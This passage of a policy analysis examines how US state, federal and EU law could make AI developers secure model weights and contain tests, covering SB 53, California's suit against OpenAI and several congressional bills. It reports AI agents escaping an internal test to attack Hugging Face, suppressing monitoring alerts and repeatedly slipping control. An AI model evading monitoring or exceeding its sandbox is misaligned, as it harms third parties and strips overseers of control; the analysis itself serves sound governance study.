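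The text of the exclusion is narrower than that. It covers deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. Under SB 53, an incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. A stronger candidate for such an incident emerged in October, when OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

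Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

### Can general law require containment?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that endangers a community, such as pollution from a factory.

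According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests were under strict control, and that it broke its own internal policies.

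If the complaint is accurate, SB 53's reporting rules had revealed little about OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents. It alleges that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he is also seeking restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards on its research systems. The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on the claims.

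The deception claim is the easiest to prove, since Bonta can compare OpenAI's assurances with what happened. But it would do little to create a duty to contain models, because a company that promised nothing about its tests would not have deceived anyone. The unfairness and nuisance claims are about the tests themselves. If they succeed, California law will require developers to contain dangerous models, even though no legislature enacted that requirement.

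Courts have disagreed about applying nuisance law outside its traditional uses. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. OpenAI could argue that a break-in that ended in July isn't a continuing danger. Bonta could best answer that argument by pointing to the count of 80.

The penalties would hardly matter. If the court treated each loss of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 of them, though the court could count violations in other ways. A court order would matter more, since it could specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests, as the FTC's order specified how Drizly must protect customer data. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have good reason to study it. The case would not settle whether a company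 must protect its model weights from theft.

A private suit targets more of the industry. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. It alleges that none of them can reliably control its models. Under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which Bonta doesn't have to do.

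### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. His order of December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court.

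An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The agencies have to persuade a court to block it, and their case against state security rules for developers is weak. Federal law mostly displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress has taken over regulation of the whole subject. Congress has passed no security rule for frontier developers, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The government could argue instead that state laws burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states because they didn't discriminate against out-of-state producers.

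The order has not stopped the states so far. SB 53 remains in force, New York completed its amendments three months after the order, and Illinois passed its law a few months later. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, welcomed the order but acknowledged "firm limitations on what the executive branch can unilaterally do".

Congress could override these laws, and some bills would do so. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When the idea returned that autumn, a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

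### Patchwork or common standard?

Supporters of state action argue that nobody else is acting. Before signing the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, Springfield Business Journal reported. States have also obtained information that the public would otherwise lack, including the number of OpenAI's lost-control incidents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states jointly demanded answers about the breach.

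Hyperdimensional argues for a federal law that would replace most state AI legislation. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and many of the 2026 bills would affect companies far outside the state. The essay argues that legislators wrote these bills carelessly and that companies will face several incompatible versions of the same idea.

Most of the essay's examples concern chatbots, pricing and employment, where the bills do differ, but the three frontier laws share their main definitions and most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard, which fits better than Levi and colleagues' "emerging patchwork". A company can meet the shorter reporting deadline everywhere and publish one framework. All three states would also let it follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if their agencies approve one. In California,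 that option covers incident reports, and a company that chose it would break state law if it then failed to follow the federal standard, even if the standard was only guidance.

The objection would be stronger if states required specific security practices. The present laws are easy to reconcile partly because they require so little. If California limited outbound data and Illinois required a different design, a company would have to rebuild the same training cluster to satisfy both. States also lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign spies, which is a good reason for a national standard at the higher security levels.

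### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company trains it in Texas. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 imposes a binding duty to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, although "adequate" is about as loose as "reasonable". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

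The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Each company first decides which attackers its defences should stop. These attackers must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final code leaves out RAND's scale and doesn't expressly require protection against foreign governments.

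The code then lists measures. A company should:

- keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit;
- authorise the people and software that can reach the weights, and review that access at least every six months;
- check the backgrounds of staff who could read or change the weights;
- run models in sandboxes, to reduce the risk that one copies itself out;
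- look for signs of tampering in training data;
- have teams attack its defences regularly.

The developer with the open server would fail on encryption and would struggle to justify 2,000 authorisations. However, the code sets no maximum number of authorisations and lets a company replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It also requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. This reporting trigger is much better than California's because it doesn't require an injury.

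Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Article 55 still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

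Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The summer's escapes have become the first big test of these powers. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

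Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. But the exemption only partly fits this case. OpenAI said the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED, and it was releasing GPT-5.6 to the public that month. The Commission can also argue that the code's security duties apply throughout a model's life, including development. However, the code can't extend the Act, so if the exemption applies, those duties are only voluntary commitments.

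### How far the rules reach into a training cluster

Neither SB 53 nor European law clearly sets a minimum level of security for an American company's unreleased models. SB 53 applies once a company starts to train a frontier model and expressly covers unreleased weights, but it lets the company decide how well to protect them. European law sets a minimum, but it is unclear whether that minimum applies to a model the company has not yet put on the European market.

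The Commission would also find it hard to check a data centre in the United States, because the Act lets it demand documents and access to the model but gives it no power to send inspectors there. If a company keeps its weights for all markets in the same cluster, the measures it takes to comply with the Act will protect the American copies too. But a company that decides the European rules cost too much can keep its newest models out of Europe, as Meta and Apple have done with some AI products.

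## What would the bills in Congress require?

The main AI bills in Congress would mostly leave a federal agency to decide how developers must protect their models. The clearest example is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their model weights, and a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those plans. A revised version from November reportedly contains no binding federal safety standards, while a newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government set them. None of these bills is law, and any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

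### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released it on June 4, 2026, two days after the President signed Order 14409. The draft would have required large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks. A Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax put the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue the previous year, the same figure as California's.

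The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines and standards on subjects such as model tampering and supply chain threats, and licensed private organisations to verify developers' work.

The draft was stricter than the state laws in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require anyone to have been harmed. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

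Most of the opposition concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

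The immediate loss to developers' own security would have been modest, since the state laws also let companies choose their own practices. The greater harm would have been that no state could require more during those three years, while the federal security guidance remained optional.

### Three tiers of developer

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill was introduced on July 23, just after the break-in at Hugging Face. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed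 doors".

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties that bear on security | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use | The same |
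| Very large frontier developer | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Let a licensed verifier judge whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months | The same |

The bill's spending test covers some companies that California's law misses. A developer that has raised billions of dollars but sells little could fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold and still count as large under the bill. But a developer with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion, and it would not have to say how it protects its model weights.

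Another weakness is that Section 3(f) lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about an eighth as many. That developer would have no duties under the bill, even though the new model's weights would be just as useful to a thief.

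### How a vague duty could become specific

The bill's main security duty, in section 4(a)(2)(G), requires a large developer's framework to include information about its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording closely follows California's SB 53, but "nonpublic" is better than California's "unreleased". A commercial chatbot's weights are plainly nonpublic while they stay on the company's servers, so the duty wouldn't end when the company launched the product. Like California's, the clause covers theft and tampering but not training methods, source code or user data.

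By itself, the clause would require no more of the developer with the open server and 2,000 employees than California's law does. But section 3(b) of the bill goes further. It orders a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue regulations that set "minimum requirements" for frameworks. The regulations must address every item on the section 4(a) list, including the security of weights, and the Under Secretary must review them at least once a year.

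Suppose the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027. The process would then run as follows:

1. The Under Secretary publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues the final rule by August 28, 2027.
2. By March 1, 2028, each large developer publishes a framework that meets the rule and hires an auditor.
3. From then on, the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its framework or whose framework falls short of the rule.

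The second step is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a rule about what the framework contains also governs what the company does. If the regulation said every framework must limit copying of the weights to 50 named people and require two of them to approve each transfer, the company would have to put those limits in its framework and obey them. The developer with the open server would have to shut out at least 1,950 employees.

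The Under Secretary could also write a much weaker rule, requiring a framework to state how many people can copy the weights. The same developer would then publish the number 2,000 and leave access unchanged. Customers and journalists would learn something useful, but the weights would be no safer.

A company would probably go to court over the stricter rule. It could argue that section 4(a) calls for "information relating to how" a developer secures its weights, which sounds like a disclosure duty. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The government could answer that "minimum requirements" must add something to the list in the statute, or Congress would have had no reason to ask for them. The government seems to have the better argument, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer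 to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could settle the matter by adding words such as "including minimum security practices" to section 3(b).

The TSA's pipeline rules work in a similar way, but the TSA approves each operator's plan before it takes effect. Section 4 of the bill does not require prior approval of AI frameworks, so a weak framework would remain in effect until an auditor, verifier or prosecutor objected.

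The timetable is also optimistic. CISA is still finishing the incident reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022. If the Under Secretary were equally slow to set minimum requirements, large developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but the frameworks would have no minimum to meet. The federal duty would then be much the same as California's.

Another objection concerns the office that would write the rule. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the office's only basis in the bill is the definition in section 2(21), which says that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the Under Secretary. The sponsors' summary mentions no budget for the office, whereas the June draft included $100 million a year. The bill lets Commerce charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The office would have six months to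 write three sets of regulations, including one on security, and NIST has not finished its own security guidance for AI developers.

### Audits and verifiers

Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying. This is sensible because an auditor's notes on how the weights are protected would help someone steal them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

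An auditor of this kind can't fault a company for promising too little, but the very large developers would also face a licensed verifier who could. That tier clearly includes Google and Meta, and almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic. The verifier would judge whether their frameworks and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition expressly includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so a verifier could criticise the open server even if the company's framework allowed it.

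The bill could also produce specific practices through verification. To get a licence, a verifier must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and Commerce must find them adequate. A verifier could adopt RAND's security levels, for instance, and Commerce could later revoke its licence if the methods became obsolete. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes this model, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market" of verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules and then freezing them. But competition could lower standards, since developers choose their verifiers and may prefer lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

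*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, regards the bill as unusually promising, but the distinction between the two upper tiers is a security weakness. A developer that spends $5 billion on a model is probably as attractive to a foreign intelligence service as one that spends $10 billion, but only the second would have an outsider judge whether its defences were good enough.

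### Incident reports and emergency orders

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their theft or alteration. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Unlike the three state laws, the bill would require developers to report stolen weights even if the weights had not yet caused any harm.

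"Loss of control" of a model is a separate reportable incident. The bill doesn't define the term, but the break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to describe as anything else. The bill exempts deception by a model during a test designed to provoke it, but the exemption doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in. The deadline would have started only when the company had reason to suspect it, which by California's account may have been days after the attack.

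The definition would probably not cover two earlier incidents. In 2023, an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology, but not its weights. In April 2026, people used Anthropic's Mythos model without authorisation, but they are not known to have reached its weights. Adding training methods and unauthorised use of restricted models to the definition would cover both incidents.

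The reports would be confidential, and Commerce would have to limit access to staff who need to see them. State attorneys general could request copies. Congress and the President would get anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028.

The fines are much larger than the states' because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that ignored a required limit on access for 200 days could owe $200 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A judge could also order the company to comply, which might matter more than the money to a company the size of Google.

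Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. An order could perhaps stop work at a company while a hostile government was stealing its model weights. It would not help enforce ordinary security, because poor storage of the weights would rarely pose an imminent catastrophic risk by itself.

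The section would also address some of the objections to the June letter that forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, which Commerce might argue is a different ground.

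### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The bill would leave laws of general application in place, so California could probably continue its consumer protection and nuisance suit against OpenAI.

The effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The word "new" suggests SB 53 would remain in force, but the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is "aimed at" statutes like SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It is also unclear whether a state could require a particular security practice, such as encrypting model weights. That requirement would not obviously concern transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but a developer would no doubt argue that Congress had already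 dealt with the security of weights in section 4.

The narrower preemption won over some opponents of the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not endorse it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The lack of a way to report matters for security because an employee is often the first to know that a company's published description of its safeguards is false.

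On September 16, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked Senate leaders for more than the July bill offered. Its signatories, including Public Knowledge, wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### The November revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the updated bill with two newer proposals and found that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says she is still talking to him.

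Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with "no binding federal safety standards". That description would fit a revision that kept section 3(b) or one that dropped it, because the July bill also set only minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, not safety standards for models. If the section remains, Commerce could still use the frameworks to require specific practices for securing weights. Without it, a federal law would do little more than California's, which holds companies to promises they write themselves.

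It is also uncertain whether the FRONTIER Act will include language on AI containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such language because of the Hugging Face incident and hoped a committee would amend and vote on the bill in September. That appears not to have happened that month, since LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a containment clause in the revised version.

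Without that language, the July bill mainly addressed containment failures after they happened. A framework had to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control. Commerce could therefore perhaps have required companies to be able to stop a runaway test within a set time. But none of the framework's required contents specifically concerned keeping a test environment isolated.

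### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who would settle the details | Who would check | Stronger state laws |
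|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Publish a framework | CAISI, through voluntary guidelines | Licensed private verifiers | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; report stolen weights | A new Commerce official, within 180 days | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | New ones blocked on the subjects the bill covers |
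| FRONTIER Act, November | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | A new Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A new Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet government safety standards; answer for a model's unintended actions | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce, mostly after 18 months | Government evaluators inside the company | Kept |

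Schiff (2026) gave his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. He particularly liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. Under a published statute, developers would at least know what they must show and could challenge the regulator's decision. But like the administration's informal reviews, the Act would control a model's release and not the security of its weights or tests, unless the regulator made good security a condition of approval.

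Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would intervene earlier. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. They could also notice an open server or a badly isolated test, which an outside reviewer with access only to the model would miss. Models would have to meet standards set by the government. Hashim and colleagues describe these as safety standards for models, so CAISI and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether they also covered the buildings, networks and staff around the model.

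The draft's liability rule may do more for containment than its standards would. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Computer crime law may not cover a company that carelessly lets an agent escape. Under the SAFE AI Act, Hugging Face could presumably have sought compensation from OpenAI without proving that anyone meant to attack it. The rule would give every developer a financial reason to isolate its tests properly, even before any agency told it how.

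Liability would do less to prevent theft. If a criminal steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the model is doing what the criminal intended, so a court might not count the attack as an unintended action for which the developer is liable. The bill could cover such cases by making developers liable for harm from stolen weights they had failed to protect adequately, but a court would then need a standard of adequate protection.

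CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. The oversight power matters for security because developers rely heavily on AI systems to monitor their agents. CAISI might, for example, require a person to be on duty whenever a model under test can run commands.

Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, since an agency must first hire evaluators and write the standards. But a few basic duties, such as encrypting stored weights and reporting their theft, could reasonably start much sooner.

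### Kill switches and hazard levels

Other proposals address developers' security more narrowly. On July 23, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, presented a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the July break-in. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a kill switch bill for the Senate.

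A tested way to shut down a model helps contain it. It might have shortened the attack on Hugging Face if someone at OpenAI had noticed the attack in time. But a kill switch can't stop a copy running on computers outside the developer's control, whether someone stole the weights or the model copied itself there. It therefore works only if the developer has kept control of the weights, a condition that the published accounts of these bills don't mention.

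*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a policy outline rather than a bill. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do at large banks.

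The outline is modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels are a good precedent for developers' security because they specify the doors, air filters and working practices a laboratory needs for a given microbe. RAND's scale would supply much of the equivalent detail for AI. The agencies would still have to decide which level of protection each hazard level demands, because hazard levels measure how much harm a model could do, while RAND's levels measure how strong an attacker the defences should withstand.

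### Prospects

Congress made little progress on AI in 2026. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate was no faster. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but senators expected neither that bill nor its rivals to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

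Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help Trahan, who sits on the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act has some Republican support from Maloy, but the draft would give the government far more power over companies than the administration has sought.

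Dropping preemption of state laws may make agreement harder. The June draft offered companies and the White House relief from those laws in exchange for federal oversight. All three leading proposals now omit that offer, which removes safety groups' main complaint but also the main reason for a reluctant Republican to vote yes. A compromise might restore some preemption in return for firmer federal duties. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a leaked version much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

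A duty to report stolen weights is probably the security measure in these bills most likely to become law. It would place little burden on honest companies, it needs no technical standard, and three states already have most of what is needed to run it. Binding security practices would take longer to put in place, even with enough votes. If either bill became law in March 2027, developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks under the July version of FRONTIER, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect in September 2028. The White House has moved faster with its voluntary accord. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, who will start work without a federal security standard to audit against.

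## What other routes could make security practices binding, and what do opponents say?

The President could make security practices binding on some AI developers without a new law, mainly by having agencies refuse to buy from companies that don't follow them. Binding every developer would take an act of Congress. Legislatures could also make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Opponents are right that any mandate costs money and gives officials power, but most of their other objections apply only to badly designed rules.

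### Security as a condition of federal purchases

On May 11, 2026, three weeks before the President signed Order 14409, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged him to have agencies give contracts only to developers whose models had passed a federal evaluation before release. The plan would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million in a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI.

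The evaluation would measure what a model can do, so the developer with the open server and 2,000 employees could pass it. But agencies could attach a security standard to their contracts in the same way. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sketches such a scheme. The White House budget office would order it, a new clause in the purchasing rules would impose it, and an AI branch of FedRAMP would run it. Outside assessors would check the developer, and FedRAMP could suspend or revoke the developer's authorisation.

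The required protection would depend on the data the model handles. A model that processes personnel or financial records would need RAND's SL1 to SL3, one used for law enforcement data would need SL4, and one used for secret intelligence would need SL5. The scheme would protect the model while the company develops it, in addition to the federal data that FedRAMP already protects.

The plan has two practical problems. Mitch and colleagues built it on a 2022 memo about software attestations, which the Office of Management and Budget has since withdrawn. Its top tier also requires a level of security that RAND considered impossible in 2024, so agencies with secret data would have to waive the rule or go without the best models.

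The legal authority for setting security requirements through federal purchasing is fairly strong. A 1949 statute lets the President set policy to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use that statute to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, because vaccination had too little to do with purchasing. The security of a product the government buys is much closer to the statute's purpose. A rule that also covered the developer's commercial copies would be easier to challenge.

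Security conditions on federal purchases wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government. If the terms are too strict, more developers may give up federal business, which limits how much agencies can demand.

### How NIST's voluntary framework became mandatory for agencies

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework shows how the executive branch can turn advice into a requirement. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, traces the process:

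1. In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write the framework, and NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private infrastructure companies. Congress confirmed NIST's role that year but kept the framework voluntary.
2. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. Agencies already had inspectors general to do the audits, so this took no new law.
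3. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework. They had 90 days to report on their risks to the budget office, which could question or cut their technology budgets.
4. Contractors adopted the framework because their federal customers used it. Ohio, Utah and other states then gave companies that followed it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

Liu contrasts the cybersecurity framework with President Obama's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make them enforceable, but industry called it excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. In Liu's view, the framework succeeded because it became mandatory only for bodies the executive branch already controlled. The government did not have that control over companies that collected consumers'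 data.

Liu thinks AI policy could follow the cybersecurity example because the government is a major customer for AI. That reasoning holds for developers that sell to the government, but developers without federal customers would remain free to ignore the standard. The Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies twelve years after NIST published it. NIST would also have to finish its guidance for AI developers first.

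### Designating developers as critical infrastructure

The President could designate frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector, or name particular developers as especially important, without asking Congress. The existing information technology sector arguably covers the large developers already. Designation mostly gives a company a responsible federal agency, warnings about threats and offers of help, but it doesn't require the company to secure anything.

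Binding duties in these sectors come from separate statutes. For decades after a 1965 blackout, the electric grid's reliability standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't follow them. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress made the standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC, an industry body, writes them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI developers before their designation had much effect.

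Obama's 2013 order also shows how a designation can leave out technology companies. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but barred the department from listing commercial information technology products or consumer services. A chatbot would arguably have fallen under that exception.

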